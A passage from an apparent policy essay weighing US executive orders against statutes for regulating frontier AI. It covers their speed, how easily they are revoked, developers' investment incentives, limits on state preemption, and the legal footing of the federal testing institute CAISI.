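The main attraction of executive orders is their speed. Order 14409 set deadlines of 30 and 60 days, while the bodies writing standards for the EU's AI Act have spent more than three years on them, and most duties in the SAFE AI Act would begin 18 months after it passed. A president can also bring together the Treasury, the NSA and CISA without waiting for several congressional committees to agree on who is in charge.

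Executive orders are also easy to correct, which is very useful for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. In the earlier example, each developer that complied with the rule wasted $300 million on a precaution that turned out to be weak. A president who learns this can end the waste in a day, but a statute with the same mistake might remain in force for years because Congress is busy or divided.

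Executive orders are easy to revoke, which weakens them even while they are in force, because developers have less reason to invest in lasting ways to comply. Suppose a developer can meet an order's requirements by building a secure testing centre for $60 million, which would save it $20 million a year in delays and so recover its cost in three years. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, long enough to save at most $25 million. A developer that expects the next order to last about as long will use a cheaper, temporary arrangement and wait for the next election. It would build the centre if it expected the same duty to last ten years under a statute.

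Orders also cannot bind the developers that matter most in an emergency, those that refuse to cooperate, unless a statute already gives the president power over them. An order cannot displace state law either. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome, but it could only tell officials to challenge them in court, put pressure on states through federal funding and draft a proposal for Congress. Presidents who want to do more tend to read old statutes broadly, as Biden did with a law from the Korean War and Trump's Commerce Department did with export controls. The results depend on whether courts accept those readings.

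Defenders of executive orders can fairly reply that the realistic alternative has often been no federal action at all. Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by December 2026, and the federal testing institute, which Trump later renamed, would probably not have been created without Order 14110. An order can also show legislators what works before they commit to it. The case for orders is strongest for things the government does itself, such as testing models, sharing intelligence about attacks and hiring experts. If a new president stops the tests, the government loses information, but no company has rebuilt its business around them. Duties that developers must plan for years ahead, such as independent audits or a shutdown capability, need a statute much more.

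The House science committee's bill would establish CAISI in law. Until the bill passes, a commerce secretary could rename CAISI again, or close it, without asking Congress.
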